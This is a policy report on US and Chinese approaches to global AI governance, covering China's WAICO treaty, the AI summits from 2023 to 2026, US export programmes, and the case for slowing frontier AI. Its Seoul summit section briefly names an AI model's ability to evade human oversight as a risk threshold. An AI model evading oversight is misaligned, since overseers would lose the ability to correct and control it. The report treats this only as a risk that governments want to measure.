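# US and Chinese Positions on Global AI Governance, and Whether an International Slowdown Is Feasible

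## The two powers, the technology and the terms of the dispute

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and their governments disagree about who should set the rules for these systems. China promotes a larger role for the United Nations and has founded its own intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The United States rejects global regulation. Many developing countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, loosely called the Global South, want a say in the rules and access to the technology. China counts itself among them. In mid-2026, leaders of the main American AI companies began to ask for slower development, which opened a further dispute about speed, but neither government has accepted the idea.

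### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights. Developers set them by running a huge body of text and other data through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. For leading models, this first stage of training covers tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and can last more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers then shape the model to follow instructions, write code or reason through a problem, a stage called post-training.

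All this takes data, specialised researchers, electricity and compute. Compute is the processing power for training and running models, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute is equivalent to 17.1 million H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick). The stock has more than tripled every year since 2022. AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York state draws at peak demand.

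Installations on that scale are hard to hide, which is one reason to start with compute when drafting a limit on AI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and less from enlarging the first training stage. A rule that capped only that first stage would miss a growing share of the progress.

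Few countries can assemble these inputs. In CNA's *US-China AI race*, from September 2026, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said of American and Chinese companies' lead over everyone else, "It's not even close." Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea and 2 from all of Europe. These counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. The list is not exhaustive, but the gap between the top two countries and the rest is far too wide for that to matter. Companies produced 87 of the year's notable models, and universities alone produced one. An agreement between the two governments would therefore have to bind private firms, which disclose less and less about how they train their best models.

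American strength lies mainly in money and hardware. The United States has 74 per cent of the world's compute, according to a White House report that Kumari (2026) cites via Fortune in *AI slow down*. Its private AI investment is 23 times China's, according to The Next Web (2026), but that comparison leaves out state funding and so probably overstates the difference. The United States also has by far the most AI researchers and developers, although the number moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. China leads in research volume, citations and patents, and its share of the 100 most cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. It is harder to establish how far ahead the best American models are, and much of the argument about slowing down depends on that.

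### Chips, downloads and state power

Governments treat these models as more than a commercial product. The *International AI Safety Report*, which uses evidence from before December 2025, says that state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

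Governments can control access to AI chips because the chips are physical goods and very few companies supply them. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. TSMC, a manufacturer based in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. The United States restricts China's access to the most advanced chips through export controls, which require a government licence to sell listed technology abroad.

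A finished model, by contrast, is a file. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Users can also remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. This lack of control alarms governments that worry about misuse, but it is the main attraction for those that worry about dependence. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, pointed out to CNA that no foreign company or state can simply switch off a model that a user has already downloaded.

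Most leading American models run on their developers' own servers, and customers reach them over the internet. After Washington delayed the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026, many members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models, according to participants in a Brookings discussion that July. Chinese developers, who are short of chips, have released powerful open-weight models that cost little or nothing to use. These models made up 41 per cent of downloads last year on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, according to Fortune figures cited by Kumari. Downloads are a better measure of reach than of capability, though reach is also a form of influence.

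Countries can combine US and Chinese technology, and Chan noted that countries already do so by running Chinese open-weight models on Nvidia chips. China's policy on open models is also unsettled. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), in July 2026 the heads of Chinese labs reported no government pressure to close their models, while the press reported that Beijing was considering export restrictions on the most advanced ones.

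### Rules, speed and lead

Debates about global AI governance often mix three questions: who writes the rules, how fast development should go, and which country leads. An answer to one does not settle the others. A government could back a strong United Nations role and still want its own companies to build as fast as they can, and China's position is close to that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wants slower development and also a longer American lead. President Trump has used an argument about leadership, that "whoever wins AI wins", to oppose calls for a slowdown. Asia Society describes WAICO as an infrastructure and training initiative, so it could succeed completely without slowing AI development.

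People use the terms for slowing AI development loosely, so this report defines them. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the speed at which frontier models improve. Pacing is the mildest kind, in which training continues but each step waits for safety work and outside checks. A pause is a temporary halt to training models beyond a set level. Amodei asks for pacing and has said that this does not mean halting training, so headlines about AI companies wanting to stop are wrong about at least the most prominent of them. Since September 2026 the US government has called AI in general "super intelligence" (SI), whereas elsewhere superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability.

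It matters a great deal whether a limit binds one country or both. Suppose that the leader is six months ahead and that both sides advance at the same speed. If the leader alone pauses, its lead is gone in six months. If the leader alone drops to half speed, the lead lasts twelve. If both drop to half speed, the order stays as it was, and the follower now needs twelve months to reach the point where the leader stands today. Amodei accepts the first part of this reasoning. As Kumari reports, he treats the American lead as the budget for any slowdown among companies in democratic countries, and would enlarge that budget with tighter controls on chips for China. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers whom such controls would hold back.)

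The sum leaves out that the follower's speed depends partly on the leader's, because followers copy. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to get its abilities cheaply. A leader who slows down gives followers less to copy, so a one-sided slowdown may shrink the lead by less than the sum suggests, though nobody can say with confidence how much less.

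A limit that applies to both countries can still favor one of them. If they agree to a ceiling at the leader's current level, the leader must stop at once while the other country catches up. If they agree instead to limit the speed of development, the gap remains. The leading country would therefore probably prefer a speed limit and the other a ceiling, even if each trusted the other to comply.

### The summits, 2023 to 2026

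A series of AI summits that began in Britain in 2023 is the longest-running attempt to get governments to discuss these questions together. The United States and China both took part from the start, though they have not always signed the same documents.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
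| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 57 countries, plus organisations | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 91 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley Park, the United States, China and other governments warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," whether deliberate or not, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep talking, but they set no limits. It is striking that the United States and China agreed to such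 strong language, and they have not jointly endorsed anything like it at a summit since.

The Seoul summit came closest to setting an actual limit. Ministers agreed to work out thresholds of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions. Their two examples were meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the full texts. China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' statement, The Independent reported at the time. But sixteen developers, including Chinese companies, signed separate voluntary safety commitments, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary,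 described these as thresholds beyond which companies would not release their models.

The ministers wanted proposals on thresholds ready for Paris, but the Paris statement has none. Its signatories "note" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and turn to wider access, market concentration, jobs and energy use. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. (The usual figure of 58 countries is one too high, since the first-day list in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes Estonia twice.) Because the statement contains no measures to slow development, the American refusal to sign reveals little about how Washington would respond to an offer of a reciprocal slowdown.

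In New Delhi both powers again endorsed the same declaration, though it had little substance. The text, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), takes note of several voluntary initiatives on access, skills, science and energy, and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It had 88 endorsements when it was released, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), and gained three more within days.

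The US and Chinese governments have both signed two summit declarations. Neither text requires any specific action, so the signatures are weak evidence for or against the governments' willingness to accept limits. They share another multilateral forum, the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all member states and first met in Geneva in July 2026.

### Chronology

- November 2023: The United States and China both join the Bletchley Declaration.
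- May 2024: Ministers in Seoul agree to define thresholds for severe risk, without China.
- February 2025: China signs the Paris statement and the United States does not.
- July 2025: The Trump administration publishes an AI action plan. Days later, as The Next Web (2026) recalled, Premier Li Qiang proposes a global AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai.
- September 2025: The United Nations launches its Global Dialogue, a day after the United States set out its opposition in the Security Council, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.
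- December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica.
- February 2026: Both powers endorse the New Delhi Declaration.
- May 2026: Washington and Beijing say that they will work together on AI guardrails, with few details.
- July 2026: The Global Dialogue meets in Geneva; 29 countries sign the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai.
- September 2026: Amodei calls for pacing and Trump opposes slowing down. Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Washington, and their governments agree to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.
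- November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI again, in Shenzhen.
- December 2026: Neither government has accepted a slowdown.

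## What China proposes

China has set out its position in three main texts and one new organisation. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. In July 2025 his government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the body that became WAICO. Xi restated the position in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, a day after 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. Nearly all of this concerns who writes the rules and who gets the technology, with very little on how fast AI should be developed.

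### From a declaration to an organisation

The 2023 Initiative is a short declaration that binds nobody. In it China asks governments to respect one another's sovereignty over AI, objects to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and calls for testing according to risk and for AI to stay under human control. It also backs talks at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* traces WAICO back to two of these principles: sovereignty, and AI as a public good that countries develop under the UN framework. (SESEC represents European standards bodies in China, so it watches Chinese standard-setting closely.)

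Later texts mostly restate the Initiative. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) pairs the promotion of AI with "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". The 2025 Action Plan, which Xinhua published in full as *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an international public good. Most of its thirteen points call for developing infrastructure, data supply, industrial uses, open-source communities, shared standards and training for developing countries. The point on safety calls for risk assessment, different rules for different levels of risk, and shared information about threats.

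Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on the day the plan came out. Chinese officials were careful to present it as a "useful supplement" to the United Nations, which they called the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). For a year no country publicly announced that it would join, and then 29 signed at once, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). *China Plants The Flag* (2026), from the newsletter aicentral, infers that there was a good deal of bilateral diplomacy behind the scenes, which seems right.

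Xi's speech the next day was his first in person at Shanghai's World AI Conference, which began in 2018. According to aicentral, Xi urged countries to embrace open-source AI and treat AI development as a collective effort, opposed "overstretching" the concept of national security, and objected to any single country claiming dominance over the technology. The rest of the speech was mostly offers to developing countries.

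### The recurring demands

Beijing uses "sovereignty" to mean that each country develops and regulates AI to suit its own circumstances, and need not share others' political values to take part in international governance. By contrast, bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies launched in 2020, tie membership to human rights and shared democratic values. The principle of sovereignty appeals to many governments and shields China's own system from outside judgement. It could complicate a slowdown agreement, because someone would have to check what happens inside Chinese data centres. But states accept treaty inspections in other fields without feeling they have given up their sovereignty, so the principle alone would not rule out inspections.

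Calling for a central UN role suits China because developing countries are a majority in the UN, while Western groups exclude China. The call also commits China to little. According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), the UN's current AI initiatives cannot produce binding regulation, and nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

Open-source access helps China's developers gain users abroad, and it appeals to the countries China is addressing, which worry about dependence. At the July 2026 conference, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, and promised to publish all of them on 27 July. Open-source access is also the Chinese demand hardest to reconcile with a slowdown, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.

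Beijing uses the phrase "overstretching" national security to mean treating ordinary trade in technology as a threat. The Business Times' *Waico*, an opinion article from Singapore, reads Xi's use of the phrase as a plain rebuttal of American policy, and the main target is surely the export controls on chips. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a more polemical version from a Chinese research institute, which argues that the world must choose between an open, multilateral path through WAICO and an American path of export controls and exclusive blocs. The charge that the controls hold other countries back is fair enough, since they are meant to hold China back. Whether they are an overreaction depends on how dangerous frontier models are, and China's own draft export controls on AI technology, from October 2026, make it harder for Beijing to press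 the complaint.

Of China's demands, human control is the closest to the concerns behind calls for a slowdown. It appears in the 2023 Initiative, and "controllability" recurs in the 2024 and 2025 texts. Almost everyone wants human control, but the texts include no test for whether a developer controls a model and give no one the power to stop a developer who doesn't.

### WAICO's founding agreement

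The agreement is a treaty, and much more specific than the declarations that led to it. Magliveras, who teaches at the University of the Aegean in Greece, has gone through it by article:

| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| Purposes (Article 2) | Human-centred AI available to all; wider cooperation without discrimination; a smaller gap in access; a collective response to risks |
| Functions (Article 3) | Civilian AI only: matching supply and demand among members, building skills, coordinating strategies, rules and technical standards, joint research and open source, support for the UN process |
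| Organs (Articles 5 and 6) | A Council, which takes the decisions and elects a chairperson, and a Secretariat |
| Voting (Article 7) | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of members present and voting; quorum of two-thirds of all members |
| Funding (Article 9) | Annual contributions from members; money from other governments, organisations, companies and individuals if the Council approves; income from projects |
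| Membership (Article 10) | Open to every state, with the Council approving applications |
| Entry into force (Article 15) | Three ratifications |
| Withdrawal (Article 17) | Written notice of at least one year |

None of these functions would let WAICO inspect a developer, license a model or penalise a member. Its work on rules consists of aligning and coordinating what governments already do. A proposal in Völkerrechtsblog, a forum for international law, had built on the Chinese idea to sketch a treaty body with authority to harmonise safety standards and to monitor, but the governments that met in Shanghai signed a weaker text. Magliveras suggests that WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles without a further treaty, but this is speculation, and nothing obliges members to try.

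Restricting the body to civilian AI narrows its scope further. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use the same general-purpose models as everyone else, so the body would be unable to discuss some of the reasons the US and China fear each other's progress.

China has no veto under the voting rule. With 29 members the quorum would be 20, and if only 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision over China's objection. (Magliveras puts the figure at 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) With 38 members the quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough. Magliveras also points out that the organisation could start work with only three members, in which case two would make a quorum and could run it by themselves.

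In practice, China's influence will come from hosting the headquarters in Shanghai, holding the signed treaty as depositary, and being the only signatory whose companies build frontier models. It will probably also pay a large share of the budget, although the scale of contributions is not yet fixed. The agreement uses the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, and takes members' wealth into account. Companies, including Chinese AI developers, may also give money if the Council agrees and the gift does not distort the organisation's aims.

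### Members and ratification

The first 29 signatories were 12 Asian and 10 African countries, plus Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November there were 38 signatories.

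No G7 or EU country took part in the founding. SESEC's list of the first 37 members also does not include India, Nigeria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia or Singapore, which is more telling because the body addresses itself to the Global South. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 members cover nearly half of the world's population, but ordinary population figures give about 40 per cent. China makes up more than two-fifths of that 40 per cent.

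Signing the treaty does not bring it into force. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. Russia's government then accepted the agreement and told the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, according to Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ*.

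That makes two of the three ratifications the treaty requires. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. A third country could have ratified unnoticed, but the available evidence suggests that the organisation had not begun work by early December 2026. In November China was still describing preparations for full operation, and SESEC found the leadership unsettled. Xi's announcement in July that WAICO had come into being was politically reasonable but legally premature. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports the remarks in which Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun recalled that announcement.

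### What China offers with it

In the July speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and research over five years. He also announced cooperation centres for ASEAN in Southeast Asia, the African Union, the Arab League, the BRICS group of emerging economies and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body. China plans to install its weather-prediction system, Mazu, in thirty countries over the same five years.

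China has offered 1,000 training places a year. If all went to WAICO's other 37 founding members, each would get about 27. That could matter a lot to a small state with a few dozen AI specialists, but hardly at all to Indonesia or Brazil. None of the pledges gives a country its own supply of advanced chips, which China itself is short of.

These are also promises by China, which it could keep even without WAICO. Several of the groupings that are to get centres include countries outside WAICO, such as India, which belongs to both BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, so a country could receive help without joining. WAICO would add a permanent forum for matching members' needs with suppliers and agreeing on technical standards. The work on standards stands out in the summary by RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization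 Established* (2026) lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising standards, making systems work together and supporting open source.

### Chinese influence or a neglected need

Outside observers tend to see WAICO as a development body that extends Chinese influence. China is the member that makes frontier models, so matching supply with demand will often mean supplying other countries with Chinese AI. Engineers who train on Chinese systems will tend to keep using them, and standards then settle around the systems already in use. The Business Times makes a similar argument, that WAICO can shape how the world uses AI without official authority. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, and leaves open whether the result will be real pluralism or the adoption of Chinese-led standards by default.

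The comparison is imperfect because a country can replace an open-weight model a year after downloading it, while one that borrows to build a port is left with both the port and the debt. Dependence is more likely to come from what surrounds the model, such as data centres, cloud services, maintenance and officials' habit of working in one particular way.

Beijing replies that it is meeting a need others neglected. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026) reported that Xi, at the Shanghai conference, described WAICO as a response to the call of the Global South. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) had used much the same words a month earlier. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative and said that every nation needs a seat at the table. His presence strengthened China's claim to be working with the UN, although WAICO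 is independent of the UN.

A study from June 2026 allows a rough test of that reply. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen instruments and institutions, one of which was WAICO itself, so there were fourteen others and not fifteen as some summaries have it. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They recorded who may join each body and how much of its machinery exists, and they scored the emphasis of its founding text on several principles at 0, 0.5 or 1. From five of these scores they calculated a single index:

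orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act scored −2, the lowest possible score. Of the eight Western or like-minded bodies, none received the top mark for attention to the global divide in AI, and six received zero. On this evidence, Beijing is right that the Western bodies left a gap.

The paper also argues that no working institution combines membership open to any state, no test of values and an agenda that puts development first. Its chart places only WAICO and China's own 2023 Initiative in that category. One objection is that the paper leaves out the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency with universal membership and a long record of work on the digital divide. The paper replies that the ITU is a technical agency, not a general forum for AI rules.

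The corner is less empty than it looks, however. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is open to all, gets the top mark on the development divide and scores +1 on the index, only half a point below the Chinese Initiative. The UN's Global Dialogue is also universal and gets the top mark on the divide. Because the index's formula subtracts safety and rights, a body that gave full weight to all five principles would also score +1, so the index cannot distinguish it from one that gives moderate weight to development. Beijing's reply is much stronger against the Western clubs than against the UN, which had already taken up the need in the forums that China says should lead.

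WAICO's score was based on its proposed design, before there was a treaty. It scored 1 out of 5 for machinery, tied for the lowest in the set, and there were open questions about who would pay and who would decide. The signed agreement answers some of these questions. On paper, WAICO now has a charter, a secretariat, voting rules, a way of raising money and a list of founding members.

The two accounts of WAICO are compatible, because a supplier can gain influence by meeting a real need. Developing countries that sign presumably know this. Once the organisation has a record, better evidence will include who runs the Secretariat, how much of the budget comes from China and its companies, whether the matching service also refers members to Indian, European or American suppliers, and whether the Council ever decides something that China opposes.

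### No proposal to limit frontier models

None of the main Chinese texts proposes a limit on frontier development. The 2023 Initiative, the 2025 Action Plan and WAICO's list of functions set no ceiling on compute or capability, no threshold at which training must stop, and no required wait between generations of models. Accounts of Xi's speech mention no such limit either. China's calls for risk-based testing, shared information about threats and human control could support a limit if governments later chose to write one. But China also calls for wider access, open release and fewer restrictions on technology, most of which would speed up development, at least outside the United States.

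WAICO would also be a poor place to negotiate a slowdown. The United States is not a member, so a limit agreed there would bind only one of the two countries that matter most. The limit also could not cover military AI. China's response to the American companies' call for slower development came outside WAICO. Any US-Chinese agreement would have to come through direct talks or a forum to which both countries belong.

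## What the United States proposes

The Trump administration wants each country to write its own AI rules, preferably light ones, and to build its AI industry on American technology. The United States has not founded a counterpart to WAICO and does not want one. At home, the administration relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Officials repeated this position with little change from July 2025 to November 2026, although they became somewhat more willing to talk with other governments about specific dangers.

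### From the Action Plan to Shenzhen

US proposals are based on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, available in full in the AGORA archive as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Two of its three parts are domestic and aim at faster innovation and more data centres. In the third, on foreign policy, the administration tells officials to export the whole American AI "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Officials are also to press allies to copy US export controls, with tariffs as a possible penalty for refusing. The administration accuses international bodies, including the UN and the G7, of promoting burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and of letting Chinese companies influence standards for facial recognition. It tells officials to argue harder inside those bodies but does not tell them to withdraw.

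The tone hardened two months later, on 24 September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide. According to the United Nations transcript, he spoke directly after a Chinese vice minister who wanted the UN to play the central role. Kratsios appealed to national sovereignty, which is also China's favourite principle, but drew the opposite conclusion about the UN. The United States repeated the message that year in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, where it called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive".

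The United States gave the fullest official version of its position at the New Delhi summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance has to be local because the needs it serves are local, and warned that fear could hold back AI as it had held back nuclear power.

In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but said that officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that they had not yet decided. In the same week Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models for security risks before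 release, again voluntarily.

On 19 November 2026, Trump told Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech, which Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* quotes at length, he described the technology as almost completely good, with some bad elements that need careful management. Read literally, the first statement rules out every international limit, including a reciprocal one with China. By "globalist" Trump may mean rules made by international institutions, and he may see a bargain between two presidents differently, but the phrase "anything to control" makes that reading unlikely.

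The Biden administration also wanted to keep the American lead, and it began the present chip controls on China, but it saw safety rules as compatible with leading. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded the order, and the Action Plan calls it the start of onerous regulation. Abroad, Biden's officials signed the Bletchley and Seoul texts and led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that 120 states had co-sponsored the resolution and all 193 members had accepted it. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, noted a change in the American tone at that Council debate.

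In one respect, though, Biden was harder on other countries than Trump. His "diffusion framework" would have restricted exports of AI chips to many friendly states, and Kratsios reminded the audience in New Delhi that it had put India in a second tier. Trump repealed the framework, so a government that cares more about getting chips than about shared safety rules may well prefer his policy.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

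The American case depends heavily on the idea that the race will have one winner. At the White House on 29 September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place, according to the Indian news agency IANS. The Action Plan's introduction, excerpted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), makes the milder claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

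Trump claims that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI gains an advantage that nobody can undo. That could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, so that a small lead keeps growing. The Action Plan makes a different claim, about market share. Once buyers settle on one supplier's chips and software, a latecomer finds the customers already taken. Kratsios made the market argument to Congress in September 2025, when he said that American chips should already be in place around the world by the time China can supply its own. MeriTalk's *State Dept. Advances ‘Full-Stack’ AI Exports With $200M Indo-Pacific Fund* reports that he called exports the most important part of the plan.

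The distinction matters for a slowdown. Competing for market share calls for selling widely, and how fast frontier models improve is secondary. Speed is decisive only if the race has a finish line. Even then, the argument is against slowing down alone, since an equal slowdown would keep the same country ahead.

There are also reasons to doubt that the AI race has a finish line after which second place is worthless. Followers have so far been able to copy much of what the leader does. The administration does not act as though second place were worthless, since it licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to the US government's broadcaster VOA. Those sales make more sense if the aim is to keep customers on American hardware. The plan's comparison with the space race also supports its case less than it seems to. In 1967, two years before the Moon landing, the United States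 and the Soviet Union signed the Outer Space Treaty, which banned nuclear weapons from orbit, while they were still competing. A defender of the policy can fairly answer that the treaty did not slow either country's rocket development, and that an AI slowdown would require much more.

A better defence is that losing a decisive advantage to China would be so harmful that a prudent American president should race even if that outcome is unlikely. But the same reasoning favours caution if there is even a small chance that AI itself will cause a catastrophe. Kratsios avoids this objection by dismissing the danger. In his Security Council speech, he listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that obstruct progress. CSIS sees this scepticism as part of the reason for the American stance on global rules, and it does seem to explain much of it.

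The administration is not consistent about AI's risks. The Action Plan warns that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattack and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it admits that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well. It calls for American agencies to evaluate those risks, partly because American models show what adversaries will have later. So the administration and the UN's supporters disagree more about how far serious risks extend and who should handle them than about whether they exist.

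### International bodies and the burden of rules

Officials also argue that international bodies are bureaucratic and open to manipulation by Washington's rivals. The complaint about bureaucracy is reasonable, since the UN's Global Dialogue first met ten months after its launch and none of the UN's current initiatives can produce binding rules. But the lack of binding power undercuts the warning about centralised control, because without it the UN cannot take charge of American laboratories. The United States also has a veto in the Security Council. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a defence of the speech, praises Kratsios for telling the UN that it will not dictate American AI policy, which nobody in the room had the power to do.

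Chinese influence is a more serious worry. China has led a General Assembly resolution on building AI skills and wants to coordinate technical standards through WAICO. One objection to the American approach is that China's influence grows when the United States stays away. The Action Plan implies the same by telling officials to use the American position in these bodies, yet Trump has ordered withdrawals from several international organisations and cuts in funding for others. An official could reply that one vote among 193 is worth little and that the United States has more influence in bilateral deals. That is plausible for trade, but much less so for technical standards, because the engineers who attend the meetings write the drafts.

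Staying out could also hurt the United States in an emergency. Axios (2025) pointed out that after an AI disaster, the country might not belong to whatever global agreement dealt with it. Helberg's list of harms worth coordinating on and the incident channel with China partly address this problem, but neither would give Washington a role in a wider response.

The remaining claim is that rules would burden the leader most. This is true of a cap on capability, and the administration tends to argue as though every rule were such a cap. But the claim is doubtful for tests, audits and reporting duties, whose cost falls more heavily on small companies than on large ones. Kratsios made nearly this point in New Delhi, when he objected that a focus on safety "entrenches incumbents". The incumbents in frontier AI are mostly American. Kratsios said in the same speech that the four largest American AI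 companies would spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and firms of that size can afford auditors.

### What Washington offers other countries

Instead of common rules, the administration offers technology, money and membership of an American-led supply chain.

| | American AI Exports Program | Pax Silica | AI SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | October 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026, under Pax Silica |
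| Who takes part | Buyers, including the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei | Seven founders; 25 signatories by August 2026 | Southeast Asian governments that want American AI |
| What they receive | Packages of chips, software, models and applications, with help to pay for them and use them | Help with buying American AI, faster shipping, training and investment | Money and technical help for AI in public services |
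| What they must do | Meet US-approved security requirements | Nothing binding so far | Use American AI in the projects it supports |

The Commerce Department runs the export programme. Companies put together packages and the government promotes them abroad, as ExecutiveGov's *Kratsios Cites US AI Adoption Initiatives at India Summit* (2026) explains. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists several inducements the administration added in February 2026. American packages can include a partner country's own leading AI companies, a branch of the Peace Corps will send technical volunteers, and a new World Bank fund and several American lenders will help with finance.

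By November the scheme had become the SI Exports Program. *'Whoever wins SI wins'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House announced it would supply cloud computing services to the Philippines and Malaysia, along with a $1 billion data centre in Brunei. CNA counts Malaysia among WAICO's members, so joining Beijing's organisation evidently does not stop a government from buying American technology, or Washington from selling it.

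Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) states the main objection in its title, and adds that Chinese open models give governments more control than a contract with an American provider. Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* likewise finds that the plan tries to create dependence on American products. Kratsios answered this objection in New Delhi: "They build it; it's yours." That fairly describes a data centre on the buyer's soil, but Washington could withhold replacement chips, and the developer of a closed model keeps control of it wherever it runs. American open-weight models would answer the objection more fully. The Action Plan encourages developers to release them but leaves the decision to the companies.

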